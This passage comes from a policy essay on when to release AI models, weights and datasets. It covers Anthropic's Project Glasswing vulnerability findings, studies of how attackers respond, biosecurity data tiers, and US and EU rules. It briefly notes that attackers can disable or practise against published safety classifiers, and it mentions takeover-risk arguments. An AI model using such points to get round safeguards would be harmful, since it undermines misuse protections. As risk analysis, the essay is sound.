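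Landolt and colleagues caution that their model can show what kind of policy is best, but not precisely how many weeks it should last. No public data exist on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from a range in which a limited window works best in the model. For Mythos Preview, early access for defenders remained the best policy at the other costs they tried, though the ideal length varied.

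They also redrew the probabilities at random 150 times, within the range of the panel's disagreement. Early access for defenders was best in 95% of these draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier step from one model to the next. But all five personas ran on the same language model and may share its mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates how uncertain the estimates are.

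The game also assumes that attackers care only about doing damage and pay nothing for their attacks, which overstates harm. It assumes that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got, which real defenders can't, so it overstates how well they respond and in that way understates harm. Each side attempts only one step a week, although an organisation with a powerful model and enough staff could work on hundreds of flaws at once.

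The attackers also cannot get a comparable model during the window, whereas adversaries in Commey's model can. AISI found that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, so a comparable one might appear around the end of a 24-week window or somewhat earlier. If it appeared earlier, the defenders would lose the last part of their lead, whatever the developer had planned.

### Project Glasswing

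Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. They were its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

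Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available at the end, so this was not a trial of the 24-week policy. In October, it instead moved the participants into a programme that offers its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals. The partners also used Mythos Preview through hosted access and never received its weights.

The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's report that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. The model made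 finding them faster. Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, so the number of fixes doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

Mozilla writes and ships its own patches, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and in those projects fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to such projects, which had patched 75, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic said progress now depended on how quickly people could check, disclose and patch flaws, and it expected many more patches before the 90-day deadline.

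Six months later, on 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Volunteers also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service and confirmed six as minor flaws.

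The ledger leaves out a lot of the work, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own products. Even for open-source projects it seems incomplete, since VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

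### More exploit code, but no clear rise in attacks

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compares the 12 Glasswing launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at launch. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. They took about as long as before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

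Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because only 13 firms had access.

Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The exploited share fell because the firms were publishing many additional flaws that attackers weren't using. With so few exploited flaws, attacks could have risen or fallen moderately without showing up clearly, although Mosk can rule out a doubling.

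The number of Glasswing flaws with published working exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms, roughly in line with the number of disclosures. Attackers had more material to work with but did not measurably exploit more flaws. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets. The study comes about as close as any to measuring opportunity and harm separately after a burst of publication.

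It doesn't show what would happen if attackers could use Mythos Preview too, since they had no access. It is also too early to tell whether the extra patches will prevent later attacks. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the project began.

Some of the benefit may have reached companies outside the project. Independent researchers, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, had to compete with Mythos Preview to find flaws in the Glasswing firms' software. Those who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Giving a model to a few defenders can therefore free independent researchers to help other companies.

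### Letting outsiders check the data

Publication helps the defenders a developer would have selected for access, as well as people the developer never thought of, some of whom find problems the developer missed.

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They could search for such images because the list was public, and they passed the links to child-protection organisations. LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, published a new version without 2,236 links to suspected abuse material.

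Outsiders could not have done this with a company's private dataset. But the same list could have led someone to the images, and withdrawing it did not remove copies that people had already downloaded or change models that developers had already trained. The benefit came from skilled people looking for the problem and a publisher willing to act on what they found.

Security professionals have long made a similar argument about tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites the view of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that open security tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. CISA expects that open AI models can bring similar benefits, but acknowledges that nobody can foresee all their uses. The comparison is most convincing for attacks on software, because defenders can repair the software.

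### Where nobody can ship a patch

Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus may not help anyone protect against it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine. The case for publication is stronger if researchers can develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time, but even then people have to manufacture it and get it to patients, which takes far longer than sending out a software update.

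If defenders can't use a release to improve their defences, the success rate stays the same. In the opening example, 150 attempts with a 50% success rate would cause 75 incidents instead of 30. Harm then rises with opportunity, as people usually assume. A single success with a contagious virus could also do more damage than many successful hacks, so the number of incidents would be a poor guide to harm.

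Flaws in physical objects can be hard to fix simply because each object may have to be replaced. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the locks, one building at a time. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. He came from computer security and had followed that field's custom of publishing flaws, but nobody could send out a fix for the locks.

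Many misuses of AI exploit habits that people don't want to give up. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that would make ordinary life harder. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company using it would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms.

Attackers can also use a published detector to improve their methods. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports this effect for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Discarding the articles that a detector recognised left ones that were harder to detect, and the detector caught these only after training on many similar examples. Defenders can keep up if they see enough of what attackers produce, but an attacker who can test articles privately has an advantage.

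Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Defenders can read the blueprint too, but it is mainly useful to people who want a bomb.

A general-purpose AI model can belong to several of these cases at once. The same weights might help a browser maker repair hundreds of flaws, a criminal imitate a voice, and someone plan work with a virus. The developer can't publish them for the first use alone, and patching the browser doesn't protect anyone from the other two.

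## Release decisions that the assumption gets wrong

Estimating the harm from every use of a model is hard, so developers and governments often base release decisions on a shortcut, such as how open a release is or whether it includes weights. Releasing more of a model doesn't always increase the risk, so shortcuts that assume it does can lead people to publish something dangerous or withhold something useful.

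### Using an openness score as a risk score

White and colleagues designed the three nested classes of the Model Openness Framework to show how complete a release is, for people who want to study or reproduce a model. A reviewer might mistake the classes for a risk scale and allow releases in Class III, the lowest, but refuse those in Class I, the highest.

Even the lowest openness class includes the final weights, which save most attackers more work than anything the higher classes add. A model's class also depends on its licence. Criminals can download the language models GPT-J and BLOOM, but White and colleagues count only GPT-J as open, because BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use it. They report that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, have no licence, so those models cannot qualify for a class, however dangerous they might be.

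The attacker from the invented cost table shows how far the class can be from the risk:

| Release | Class | Work left for an attacker who starts from nothing (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| A toy model that is useless for the hazardous task, with every component under an open licence | I | 100 |
| Weights (W) with full documentation, under open licences | III | 20 |
| The same weights without documentation, under a restrictive licence | None | 20 |
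| Hazardous data (D), when W is already public | None, because a dataset is not a model | 5 |

Trying to earn a class could increase risk. White and colleagues require developers who write their own tests to publish them in full, even for Class III. Under a literal reading, a developer who had written expert questions about biological weapons would have to publish them.

A reviewer should instead ask what the model can do and which components a particular attacker still lacks. The class is still useful for its original purpose of showing whether outsiders have what they need to check a developer's claims.

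### Rules that look only at weights

Weights deserve a lot of attention, but a rule that covers only weights can miss the release that makes an attack possible. NTIA's 2024 report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* set out the US test for marginal risk. It used a definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 that excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA acknowledged that this left out many highly capable open models and that smaller models might come to match larger ones.

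The models in the data-filtering experiments all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so none would have met the definition. A dataset wouldn't meet it either, because it has no parameters. If a developer published W and someone else then published D, a reviewer who looked only at weights would examine the first release and ignore the second, even though the second makes the project feasible for an attacker with 10 person-weeks.

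President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, focuses on models' hacking ability instead of their size. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies must develop classified tests of this ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for publishing a model.

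In August, the White House showed companies its framework for these reviews, which again used weight release as a criterion. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from US companies are exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped. Under the reported rules, a US developer can therefore avoid a review by publishing its model's weights.

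Testing an open-weight model is most useful before anyone has downloaded it, whereas a developer can still restrict a hosted model if a problem turns up after launch. There is still a case for this exemption, because if open models stay several months behind closed ones, the government will usually have tested something more capable already.

Outsiders can't check the details because the White House has not published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody had yet explained which models the framework covers. On 29 September, the White House released another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating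 them.

The most detailed proposal for controlling data concerns pathogens. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels; this includes the vast majority of biological data |
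| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect |
| BDL-3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread and how severe they are |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains |

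BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would get stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and they can take away only results that pass a check. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, because those weights might be as useful to an attacker as the data.

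The proposal applies only to new data that the public doesn't have yet. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing can do a lot of good.

Controlling the data an attacker needs for fine-tuning makes open model releases less worrying. A government that regulates only weights therefore has to restrict models more tightly than one that can also protect a few datasets.

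The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about that trait. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If models can work out BDL-3 traits from BDL-1 data, guarding the higher levels will achieve less. The filtering experiments gave mixed evidence on this.

### Withholding what mainly helps defenders

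In their November 2026 framework, which the social enterprise Concordia AI developed with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend documentation even for the lowest-risk releases, so that outside researchers can examine the model. As an example of good practice, they also cite releasing the weights with a safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous requests or answers. A developer who believed that every extra disclosure adds risk would instead publish the weights without test results, documentation or a safety classifier.

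Anyone who runs the weights can switch the classifier off, but it can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give companies a starting point for protecting their own products. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, and whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer. A hospital choosing a model needs this information, which saves an attacker very little work.

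These disclosures can still help attackers somewhat. Documentation saves them trial and error, and they can practise against a public classifier until a request gets through. Whether misuse becomes easier overall depends on whether defenders gain more.

Suppose 20% of the products built on an open model use a classifier. Attacks succeed 10% of the time against these products and 90% of the time against the rest, so the overall success rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%. The developer then publishes a good classifier, and the share of products that use one rises to 60%. Because attackers can practise on it, they now succeed 20% of the time against protected products. The overall rate is now 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 90% = 48%, about a third lower than before, even though protected products have become easier to attack. Publication would raise the overall rate only if practice raised the success rate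 against protected products above about 63%.

This calculation assumes that attackers choose products at random. If they can find the unprotected ones, they will succeed 90% of the time before and after, and the classifier will help only the companies that use it.

Releasing test materials requires more care than releasing test results. A developer can publish how well a model did on a biology test and how the test worked, while sharing the most hazardous questions only with vetted testers. If the developer withheld the results too, companies would have to guess what they need to guard against.

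EU law rewards some disclosure. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. A provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the architecture and usage. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption makes sense if the public information tells regulators and businesses much of what the private documents would.

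The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security, whether or not the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the voluntary code of practice explaining these duties stresses safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, because developers can't easily monitor open models after release.

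This is a better design than a rule that treats openness itself as the danger, but it has the same gap as the US definition. Training the largest protein model in the filtering experiments took about 1/1,750 of the 10²⁵ operations, and such a specialised model probably would not count as general-purpose. These duties also don't cover someone who publishes a hazardous dataset without a model.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according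 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Gao notes that lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as some uses in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. But a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as one of nine banned practices, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover any of them.

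### Baselines that go out of date

A comparison with other models that is correct at release can be misleading a year later. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy told NTIA that open models took about 18 months to match closed ones, while the company Unlearn.AI suggested 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months.

Suppose the developer of a leading closed model expects that publishing its weights would cause 12 extra incidents a year until someone else publishes an equivalent model. The release would add 18 incidents if that takes 18 months, but only 4 if it takes four months. A developer that relied on the longest estimate from 2024 would therefore overstate the added harm more than fourfold.

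An old baseline can also make a release look too safe. The American company Thinking Machines recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk.

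That is a serious effort, and Thinking Machines also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio might make harmful skills easier to use. But it compared them with the open models of mid-2026, and that comparison can't show what people will be able to do with Inkling in 2028, when they have better software and training methods. The company itself expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

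NTIA recommended that the government keep monitoring for early warning signs, such as new abilities in closed models, which open models would probably acquire within months or years. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any major change to its training, tools or release method, and check from time to time whether many small increases in risk have added up.

New tests can also support releasing a model. A model that was too dangerous to release in January may be acceptable in December if software companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit. If the weights are already public, a worrying result can't undo the release, but testers can warn defenders, and developers can consider the result in their next release decision.

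### Better on balance but still dangerous

With the baseline values in Commey's comparison of four release policies, publishing safeguarded weights gave higher welfare than keeping the model on the developer's servers. But welfare was negative under all four policies, so it would be a different mistake to conclude that the safeguarded release was safe.

An average can also hide the value of waiting. Let G be the total benefit of releasing a model's weights, p the chance that the model turns out to enable severe misuse, and C the damage if it does. Releasing now is worth

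G − pC

on average. Suppose the developer could instead offer hosted access for a year, at a cost of w in lost benefits, and learn during that time whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish the weights only if they were safe, so waiting is worth

(1 − p)(G − w).

If G is 10, C is 60 and p is 10%, releasing now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. A developer that considered only this number would publish, because it is positive. But if the delay reduces the benefit by w = 2, waiting is worth 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2. In general, waiting is better if w is less than p(C − G)/(1 − p), which is about 5.6 here. The developer gains from waiting because it can still publish the weights later, but cannot retract them once they are out.

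Waiting helps only if the developer learns something from the year of hosted access about how people would misuse the weights. Otherwise, the developer faces the same gamble as before and has lost 2 units. Waiting is also less valuable if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, because the misuse may then happen anyway.

Legal powers do little to change this. The EU's AI Office can order a company to stop offering a model, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues divide models into green, yellow and red zones, and would suspend the release of any model in the red zone. If new evidence moves a published model into that zone, they can recommend only measures outside the developer's control, such as action by the websites that distribute it.

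### How much evidence to demand

People who agree that release is irreversible still disagree about who should have to prove what. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce in a less burdensome way.

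The article makes a good case that restricting model releases also harms people. If the best models are all closed, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies whose products they can't inspect or adapt. Licensing and liability rules are also easier for closed developers to follow, since they control who uses their models. Misuse can be stopped at other points, for example by companies that sell DNA or fix software. The article still allows for some obligations, such as outside evaluation and a documented decision before release.

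In August 2025, AI Frontiers based its argument partly on the premise that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That premise is weaker now, because eight months later Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Demanding confident evidence is also risky when the decision is permanent, because the clearest evidence about a new ability may come only from its misuse. But dependence on a few suppliers may also be hard to reverse.

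Some people whose greatest fear is an AI takeover think that releasing open models could be better on balance, even if the models help amateurs make biological weapons and many people die. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so if such models raised the annual chance of a similar pandemic by a third of a percentage point, they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Release could still be better, on this view, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public might take the danger of AI more seriously.

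This view depends on numbers that nobody knows well, including how many people would attempt such an attack and how much useful research would follow. So far, safety researchers have worked mostly with small open models, so they might gain little from the largest ones. Developers could also provide some of the same benefit by giving outside researchers better access to closed models. The case for release gets weaker as models become able to design new pathogens or greatly speed up AI research. But the argument at least makes clear that someone can judge a release to be the better choice and still expect it to kill people.

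Staged release is meant to provide evidence before a developer publishes the weights, which is permanent. Thinking Machines suggests starting with hosted access for a small group, then opening monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines sells, can be an intermediate stage that lets defenders build specialised tools. The company stresses that the stages need not end with open weights.

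It has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. Without these criteria, a staged release may be just a slow full release. Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3, releasing it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and finally to everyone as weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this as a practical example.

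*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access that stop short of full release for some models. Verified researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they apply for access to medical records in the UK Biobank. Others could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't let them copy it. The sandbox is safer because one dishonest or careless person can leak downloaded weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The paper also acknowledges that some future models may not be safe to release at any tier.

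According to the same report, releasing weights, data and code together "expands the attack surface". Such a release usually does create more opportunities for misuse, but to decide which release tier a model belongs in, a developer also has to know who would use those opportunities and what defenders would do.

### What to state before an estimate guides a decision

A finding such as "releasing these weights adds little risk" is too vague to act on. Analysts should state five things along with it. The last column fills them in for an invented decision about W:

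| Item | What the analyst should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose effort the estimate measures, what they already have, how much they can spend and roughly how many there are | People with no base model and 10 person-weeks to spend; perhaps 900 of them |
| Comparison set | Exactly which releases or kinds of access the analyst compared, and which substitutes are available | W compared with no release, when D is private and no equivalent weights are public |
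| Date | When the comparison was made, how long it should hold and what would require a new one | December 2026; repeat if D or a rival's weights come out, or if new tools halve the remaining work |
| Defender response | What defenders would do with the release, how long it would take and which harms they could not prevent | Software companies could fix flaws within three months; no comparable defence against a new virus |
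| Irreversibility | What the developer could learn by waiting, and what it could still do if the estimate proved wrong | Six months of hosted access would show what people try to do; after release, nobody could recall the weights |

With these entries, releasing W leaves 20 person-weeks of work, so none of the 900 people can finish the project yet. Someone with 20 person-weeks available could finish it. If somebody also published D, only 5 person-weeks of work would remain, and all 900 could finish. If the developer thinks D is likely to be published within a few years, it should decide about W as if D were already public.
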